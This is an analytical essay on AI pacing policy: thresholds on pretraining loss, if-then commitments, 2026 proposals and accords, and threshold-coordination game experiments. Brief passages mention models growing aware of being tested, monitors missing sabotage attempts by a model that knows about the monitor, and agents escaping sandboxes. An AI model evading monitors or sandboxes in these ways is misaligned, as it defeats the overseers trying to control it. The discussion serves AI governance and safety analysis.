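Earth scientists faced a similar problem. In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed *planetary boundaries*, a set of limits on human pressures such as greenhouse gases and fertiliser. For each pressure, researchers estimate the range in which dangerous change could begin and set the boundary at the low end. A 2015 update gave a range of 350 to 450 parts per million for carbon dioxide, so the boundary was 350. Carbon dioxide had passed that level in the late 1980s, two decades before the framework was proposed. People who adopt a cautious limit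 may therefore find they have already passed it.

The low end is only a starting point, because people keep moving while they detect the danger, decide what to do and act. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is shouldn't wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may work less well than expected. The limit should therefore be at

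low end of the range − pace × reaction time

Pretraining loss is one example. OpenAI's Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger could also begin in this range. Loss falls as models improve, so the cautious end of the range is 0.70, and to set the limit we add the expected fall in loss during the reaction time instead of subtracting it. The table uses the pace of OpenAI's progress before February 2026, the pace since then, and twice that pace.

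| Reaction time | Loss falls by 0.022 a year | By 0.156 a year | By 0.312 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.726 |
| 3 months | 0.706 | 0.739 | 0.778 |
| 6 months | 0.711 | 0.778 | 0.856 |

At the old pace, a company that needed six months to react could wait until its model's loss had fallen to almost 0.71. At the new pace it would have to stop at about 0.78, and OpenAI has already passed that limit by training a model with a loss of about 0.76. For the limit to be below that model's loss, the company would have to react in less than five months, or about ten weeks if the pace doubles again.

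A company in this position can react faster, slow down or learn more. Slowing down and learning more both allow a later limit. If the company halved its pace, a six-month reaction time would require a limit of about 0.74. If research showed that nothing dangerous could begin before 0.68, the limit at the present pace would be just under 0.76.

The pace of progress is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A developer that allowed for a doubling when the pace had tripled would have only two thirds of the margin it needed.

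One advantage of loss is that developers can forecast it before they train a model, so they can tell when a planned model would cross the limit and decide not to train it. They get no such advance warning of a danger that appears only after later training, or only when many agents work together.

### If-then commitments

Developers began to publish *if-then commitments* in 2023. These are promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or stop. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

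Anthropic's first policy included an explicit safety margin. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities each time the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the dangerous level was still a sixfold increase away. In the worst case, a model would pass the warning level just after one test, and its effective computing power would grow almost fourfold before the next, leaving growth by a factor of about 1.5 before the dangerous level. The company would then have about two months to react if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, or about one month if it grows a hundredfold.

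Later versions give companies more ways to loosen their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development for "Critical" ones, but it lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping would do little good if others continued. Its newer policy relies more on published risk reports and safety goals. In practice, the "then" in these commitments has usually meant more protection around a model and rarely a halt, as with the models that companies released in 2025 without ruling out biological risks.

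### The pacing proposals of 2026

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a country or internationally. The word still covers very different policies. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack plans nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that may never come.

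Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

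The November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, which Lifland quotes in part:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.
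5. Companies and governments pace the frontier itself.

Amodei would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. To control the pace of AI development, he favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

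In November, Pachocki proposed *common limits* based on loss "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to pass the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki also expects that in the range from 0.70 to 0.68, the main ways of checking alignment will work less well and models will be more aware of being tested. The tools for judging whether to continue could therefore fail at about the point where people need them most. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI's Altman endorsed the proposal.

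Anthropic's Kaplan replied that loss is too narrow a basis for a limit, and would use several measures. A limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed the far more capable o3. A second limit on the capability score could have stopped o3. If developers must stop at whichever limit they reach first, they will miss fewer dangers but also stop more often when there is no danger. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that Kaplan's proposal includes evaluators inside the companies, while Pachocki's essay includes no outside checks.

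### What companies have done so far

Anthropic's delay of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, is effectively an if-then commitment, because the company wanted to meet a higher standard of alignment and security first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, when a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could become longer. According to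 The Rupture Brief, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that their company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost".

Several groups have estimated how much time such measures gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models the effect of waiting periods on when artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that auditors verify the figures, and that companies then shift much of that computing power from capabilities research to safety research and customers.

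| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | A year until AI progress becomes explosive | Larsen and Dean |

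The waits are assumed to apply to every new model from now on. The estimates for the delay and the waits are medians or single runs, and they are very uncertain. They roughly agree, but they don't independently confirm each other, because Gould and Bostock use a model from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland, Larsen and Dean belong to.

The six weeks shrink to two or three days because Anthropic's research continues, so when pretraining begins in January, the company can use whatever it has learned since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and Amodei can both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead from a delay that hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive.

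A waiting period gains more than its own length because it applies again and again. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that its speed is proportional to the capability, C, of the model in use. With a wait of w, researchers always use the model from a time w ago:

dC/dt = g · C(t − w)

Capability then grows at a rate λ that satisfies λ = g · e^(−λw), where g is the growth rate without the wait and w is the length of the wait. If capability would otherwise double every 12 months, a 60-day wait stretches this to 13.3 months. Doubling times of six and three months become 7.2 and 4.2 months. The wait slows fast progress by a larger percentage than slow progress, which is useful when nobody is sure of the pace. But it never stops progress, so developers would still reach any threshold that lies ahead.

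### Gaming the measure

A company could easily evade a limit on loss by making its models look worse than they are. If a model with a loss of 0.69 set aside 2% of its probability for random tokens, its loss would rise to about 0.71, and the company could undo the change afterwards. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z.

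Auditors would catch tricks this crude, since they could read the training code, inspect the data and train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. But a company may have good reasons to change how its models split up text, or to train them to predict several tokens at once, so it is harder to say when those changes count as cheating. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would notice the worst abuses and that the companies could then tighten the standard. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

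### Training that the limit doesn't cover

As Kaplan warned, companies under a limit on loss could turn to reinforcement learning instead. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given loss has risen 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. A limit on loss might therefore slow progress by half at most. It could easily slow progress less, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

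Larsen and colleagues think pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A limit on loss would not prevent this, but they still support one. They see the gap as a reason to add other limits, and would see it as a reason to reject this limit only if it crowded out better ones. Capping the computing power for all capabilities research would close much of the gap, because the cap would cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

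### Progress that builds up under a limit

*Overhang* is unused progress that builds up under a limit, which developers can put to use quickly when the limit ends. If companies can't train stronger models but keep looking for better methods, they will have a stock of methods ready to use. Someone could also steal those methods and use them first.

Suppose a company's capability rises by one unit a month and the danger begins at 18 units. A limit holds capability at 6 for a year, but the company's research continues at full speed. When the limit ends, the company needs three months to catch up with its old trend, so it advances by five units a month. It reaches 18 only 2.4 months later than it would have without the limit.

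The company's limit also changes which models safety researchers have time to study. Without the limit, they would have had 12 months to study models between 6 and 18. Now they have 12 months with models at 6, then 2.4 months for the rest. Whether this helps depends on whether they can learn most of what they need from the weaker models or the important problems appear only in the stronger ones.

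Catching up also makes the next limit harder to set. With a three-month reaction time, a limit at 15 would be early enough at the old pace, but at five units a month it would have to be at 3, which the company passed long ago.

Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A cap on research computing leaves chips that companies can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves stronger models in reserve. They think overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained earlier. Developers can also lift the limit gradually. If the company in the example is allowed to advance only one unit a month after the freeze, it reaches 18 a full year late. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well, so that less overhang builds up.

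### When to lift the limit

The condition for lifting a limit can be so vague that companies meet it too easily. Under one popular approach, a developer has to present a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that a model is safe, and outside auditors can halt development if it doesn't convince them. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Lifland accepts that contested judgements are probably unavoidable but still wants the government to be able to block models, because leaving the decision to the companies would be worse.

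Pachocki's milestone would be easier to check if it included a number. For instance, companies could agree to stay below the limit until a new monitor misses fewer than 1% of sabotage attempts. To be 95% confident of this, outside testers would have to plant about 300 attempts and see the monitor catch every one. Even then, the planted attempts might not resemble those of a model that knows about the monitor.

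Outsiders also need to know whether a company is really holding back. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replies that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Evaluators inside the company could check without waiting for a whistleblower.

Other critics fear that people will never meet the condition, or never restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends in the short run on enormous investment, which depends on momentum, and that a pause would probably frighten investors away and leave only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart for an extremely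 long time, because they are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. This is a good answer to the fear that AI would never come, but a weaker one to the fear of a long slump, since investors could remember AI and still take decades to fund it on the same scale again.

### How fast safety research would have to learn

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three abilities: developing AI safely, tracking its risks and restraining its development. A limit relies on tracking and restraint to gain time to get better at developing AI safely. The value of that time depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The table shows an invented case in which the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research lowers it by a fixed share each year.

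| Yearly fall in risk | Risk after 126 days | Risk after two years | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 19.6% | 298 years |
| 10% | 19.3% | 16.2% | 28 years |
| 50% | 15.7% | 5% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 9% | 0.2% | 16 months |

Amodei wants to slow down without pausing. In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because AI will bring great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and careful developers can make it safe. The September essay says that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This assumes a rate like those in the last two rows, and Amodei bases that assumption on how much researchers can now learn from current models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the right choices can make the risks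 very small. Even if the assumed rate is right, Gould and Bostock's estimate suggests that a 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, so Amodei's plan depends heavily on the other measures.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, it would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI does much of the research. His view is closer to the second row, where a two-year slowdown achieves little and only a very long one makes the risk small.

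Someone can oppose any slowdown and still believe that safety research works. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, partly because everyone alive would die anyway without it. Suppose that never building it is as bad as the catastrophe, and that a pause has a 10% chance of ending AI development for good. To break even, the pause has to lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 11%. That takes ten months if the risk falls by 50% a year, and more than five years if it falls by 10% a year. If the chance that development never restarts is 20% or more, no amount of safety research makes the pause worthwhile.

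A short delay could provide some evidence about how fast the risk falls. If a year of work cuts the risk by 90%, six weeks would remove almost a quarter of it, and evaluators who ran the same security and monitoring tests before and after might see a clear improvement. If a year of work cuts it by only 10%, six weeks would remove about 1%, which no existing test could detect.

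## Choosing when several companies or states approach the threshold

Most of the travellers, towns and companies so far have chosen alone. When several share a threshold, one can hold back and still suffer the catastrophe because another kept going.

Suppose ten farms share the shallow lake, and each can save 10 by letting one extra tonne of fertiliser run off. If the lake turns murky, every farm loses 50. If everyone knows the lake turns murky at 20 tonnes and the farms' combined runoff is just under that, no farm wants to add its extra tonne, because it would save 10 but lose 50.

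Now suppose the farms together put in 15 tonnes, know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 25, and must all choose at once whether to add one more tonne each. Each extra tonne raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. The farm that adds it loses 5 on average, which is less than the 10 it saves, but the ten farms together lose an average of 50. If every farm therefore adds a tonne, the total reaches 25, the lake is certain to turn murky, and each farm saves 10 but loses 50.

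Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, analyzes this difference for climate agreements. An agreement is self-enforcing if no country would gain by leaving it. When the threshold is known, a country that cuts its emissions slightly less than it promised brings on the whole catastrophe, and that threat enforces the agreement. The same shortfall raises the expected damage only a little if the threshold is unknown.

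In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries have to cut emissions by a total of 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. The cuts are worth making if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, and countries will keep to their shares if it would cost each at least 421. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere from 590 to 610 units, the cuts are worth making at a cost of 55 per country, but Barrett calculates that countries will keep to their shares only at 8,703. The paper's own payoffs put that last figure at only about 590, because a country that cuts one unit less saves 29.5 and raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 20. The same calculation gives 3,150 for a range of 550 to 650, which still supports Barrett's conclusion that uncertainty about the threshold makes countries less likely to keep to their shares.

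Knowing the threshold doesn't guarantee that the farms will stay below it. A farm that expects the others to exceed 20 tonnes has no reason to hold back, so the farms need a way to assure each other that they will limit their use. Barrett describes an earlier experiment in which the players knew the threshold but could not communicate, and only half of the groups avoided disaster.

### Games with poker chips

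In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

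Ten groups played each of four versions. In the first, the group needed exactly 150 chips. In the second, it still needed 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the group needed between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set the number after everyone had contributed. The fourth had both kinds of uncertainty.

| What was uncertain | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided disaster |
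|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the loss did not reduce it. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster, and the best of them had a 20% chance. If all ten players in a group had bought all their chips, they would have been safe and each would have gone home with €30, compared with €20 if they had all bought only the cheap chips.

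When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because a single player broke a pledge. When only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets, but 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged. They were using proposals and pledges to get others to pay.

Students who play once for a few euros are a rough proxy for governments that negotiate for decades. The experiment may overstate how well governments would cooperate, because its players knew the exact odds. In a later experiment that withheld the odds, players cooperated even less, though groups did better if members signalled early that they would contribute.

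### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) uses the same game with five ranges for the threshold. An expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, after a €0.05 return. If the range is w chips wide, buying one fewer chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. Players should therefore cooperate only if w is below 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

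| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the third and fourth rows, disaster was certain for every group. The results in the first and last rows exactly match the 2012 results, so they may come from the same groups.

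A measurement that removes most of the uncertainty can therefore achieve nothing, and a small further improvement can then make cooperation possible. For the ten farms, the range must be narrower than about 50 / 10, or 5 tonnes. If a survey narrows the range from 15–25 tonnes to 17–23, a farm that adds an extra tonne faces an expected loss of about 8, and every farm still adds one. If a second survey narrows it to 18–22, the expected loss rises to 12.5, and the farms can hold at 18. Someone who judged the first survey by its effect on the farms would call it a failure and might cancel the second.

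The dividing line also depends on the stakes. If disaster had cost each player €100, the line would have been at about 105 chips, and even the widest range should have allowed cooperation. High stakes might also encourage cooperation on AI, since a company that caused human extinction would lose everything too, but the model assumes that everyone agrees on the odds, and AI developers don't. Some may also think that a rival will cross the threshold anyway, or that losing the race would be almost as bad as the catastrophe. Better knowledge of the threshold's location could settle the disagreement about the odds, but it would do little to change the other two beliefs.

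People can also set a sharp limit themselves. If the ten farms agree to stay at 15 tonnes and set a fine of more than 5 for each extra tonne, nobody gains by adding one, even though the true threshold is unknown. Barrett gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. In AI, a limit on computing power or pretraining loss could work the same way if the penalty for passing it were large enough. The parties would then need to measure each other's conduct reliably, which is easier than finding the threshold.

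### When people have something to lose

The countries in Barrett's model choose only once. In Diekert's game, users of a shared resource choose again in every period, and they lose all future benefits from the resource if they cross the threshold. Under these conditions, not knowing where the threshold is can also keep users cautious.

In the earlier example, the threshold lies anywhere from 0 to 10 and each period counts for 95% of the one before. When ten users share a level of 5 equally, each gets the square root of 0.5, or about 0.7, per period, which is worth about 14 in total if everyone stays there permanently. A user who took everything that was left would get about 2.3 once and nothing afterwards. Smaller increases would also leave a user worse off, so each user does best to keep their use unchanged as long as the others do.

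Users who start with less take too much risk. For ten users starting at 0, the best level for the group is about 3.5, the same as for a single owner, with a 35% risk of destroying the resource. By Diekert's formula, if each user chooses for itself, they go to about 5.1, with a 51% risk. They go further because each gets the whole immediate gain from its own extra use, while all ten share the danger. But everyone also benefits from learning that a higher level is safe, which gives each user a reason to let others take the risk. In this example, that incentive is too weak to prevent the excess.

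Caution is never the only possible outcome, because users who expect the others to take everything do best by taking as much as they can, whatever the starting level. The cautious outcome therefore depends on users trusting each other to hold back, as well as on the value of what they already have.

By this reasoning, a company that earns a lot from its present AI models has more reason to hold back than a newcomer with little to lose. But Diekert's users keep their safe level as long as nobody crosses the threshold, whereas an AI company's present models lose much of their value as soon as a rival releases better ones, even if that release is safe. Holding back therefore protects the company's earnings only if its rivals also hold back.

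### What rivals learn about each other

Publishing measurements of AI capability can also show who is ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper, models a race in which each competitor can give up some safety to go faster and a disaster harms everyone. It compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public.

Public information about competitors' progress has two opposing effects. Competitors who learn that they are far apart have less reason to cut corners on safety, because the others can't catch up with the leader, but those who learn that they are close may cut corners to win. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If a one-month lead gives a company a 95% chance, two companies that discover they are level will both be tempted to skip a month of safety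 tests, whereas they would gain little by skipping them if the lead gave only a 55% chance. In the model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. A race is also more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can still cause the disaster.

According to Amodei, leading US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so precise comparisons would often reveal a close race. How decisive a lead would be depends partly on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Publishing an exact ranking would be riskiest if that loop sustains itself, because a small lead can then grow quickly.

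Companies can share evidence of danger without publishing how they rank against each other. If one company reports that agents escaped from a sandbox, every developer learns of the danger but learns little about who is ahead. Pretraining losses are more sensitive, even though rivals can compare only how fast the losses fall.

### The agreements of late 2026

Evaluators inside AI companies can check whether a company is keeping its promises, though they can't remove the uncertainty about the threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, players learned what the others had contributed only when it was too late to respond. If evaluators at every leading company reported breaches quickly, each company could promise to hold back for as long as its rivals did. Evaluators at only one company can't support such a promise, because they can't see what the others are doing.

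The White House Accord on Super Intelligence places some outside checks on six companies. President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

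In December, they set a deadline of 31 December for each company to form its internal team and hire an auditor, and of 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for its controls, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

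The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Its four layers could reveal whether a company's own controls work, but they include no common limit on capability and no penalty for passing one, so each company can satisfy all four and still race.

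The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November, has more signatories but similar gaps. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help everyone learn from near misses. But the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

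The talks between the United States and China have produced even less that either side could check. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't show how fast the other is developing AI, so neither could safely make its own restraint depend on the other's.

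### Holding back while others go on

Suppose three companies have all reached level 5 in the running example and plan to go to 6. If they share one fixed threshold, the chance of crossing it is 20% whether one company goes or all three do. A company that stops alone gives up its gain and doesn't make anyone safer.

Some dangers are separate for each company, such as the chance that its own agents escape during a test. If three companies each independently have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 27%. If one stops, the risk falls to 19%, even if the other two continue.

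A leader can also gain time by stopping when the threshold is shared. If it is three months ahead, the others need three months to catch up. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every year, the risk falls to about 17% in that time. But the rivals have to use the research too, so a leader that stops should publish what it learns about safety.

Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that such a slowdown would probably require international coordination. A slowdown in one country can still help prepare for an agreement by giving companies practice with waiting periods.

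A careful company may fear that if it stops, a careless one will take the lead. If its own system would carry a 10% risk and its rival's 30%, and only the first system matters, stopping triples the risk. Anthropic used a milder form of this argument when it dropped its general promise to stop training. The argument can be correct for one company, but if every company believes it is the most careful, at most one is right and all of them continue.

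One of Lifland's reasons for pausing before there is a deal is to show China that the United States is serious. A pause is more convincing than a pledge because it requires a sacrifice. Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave up nothing by pledging, and they mostly broke their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. A pause may still fail to persuade a rival that can't verify it or that sees a chance to take the lead. Setting an end date limits the loss if nobody joins. A company or country that pauses alone for six weeks loses at most six weeks of its lead, and it can then offer a longer pause on the condition that others stop too.
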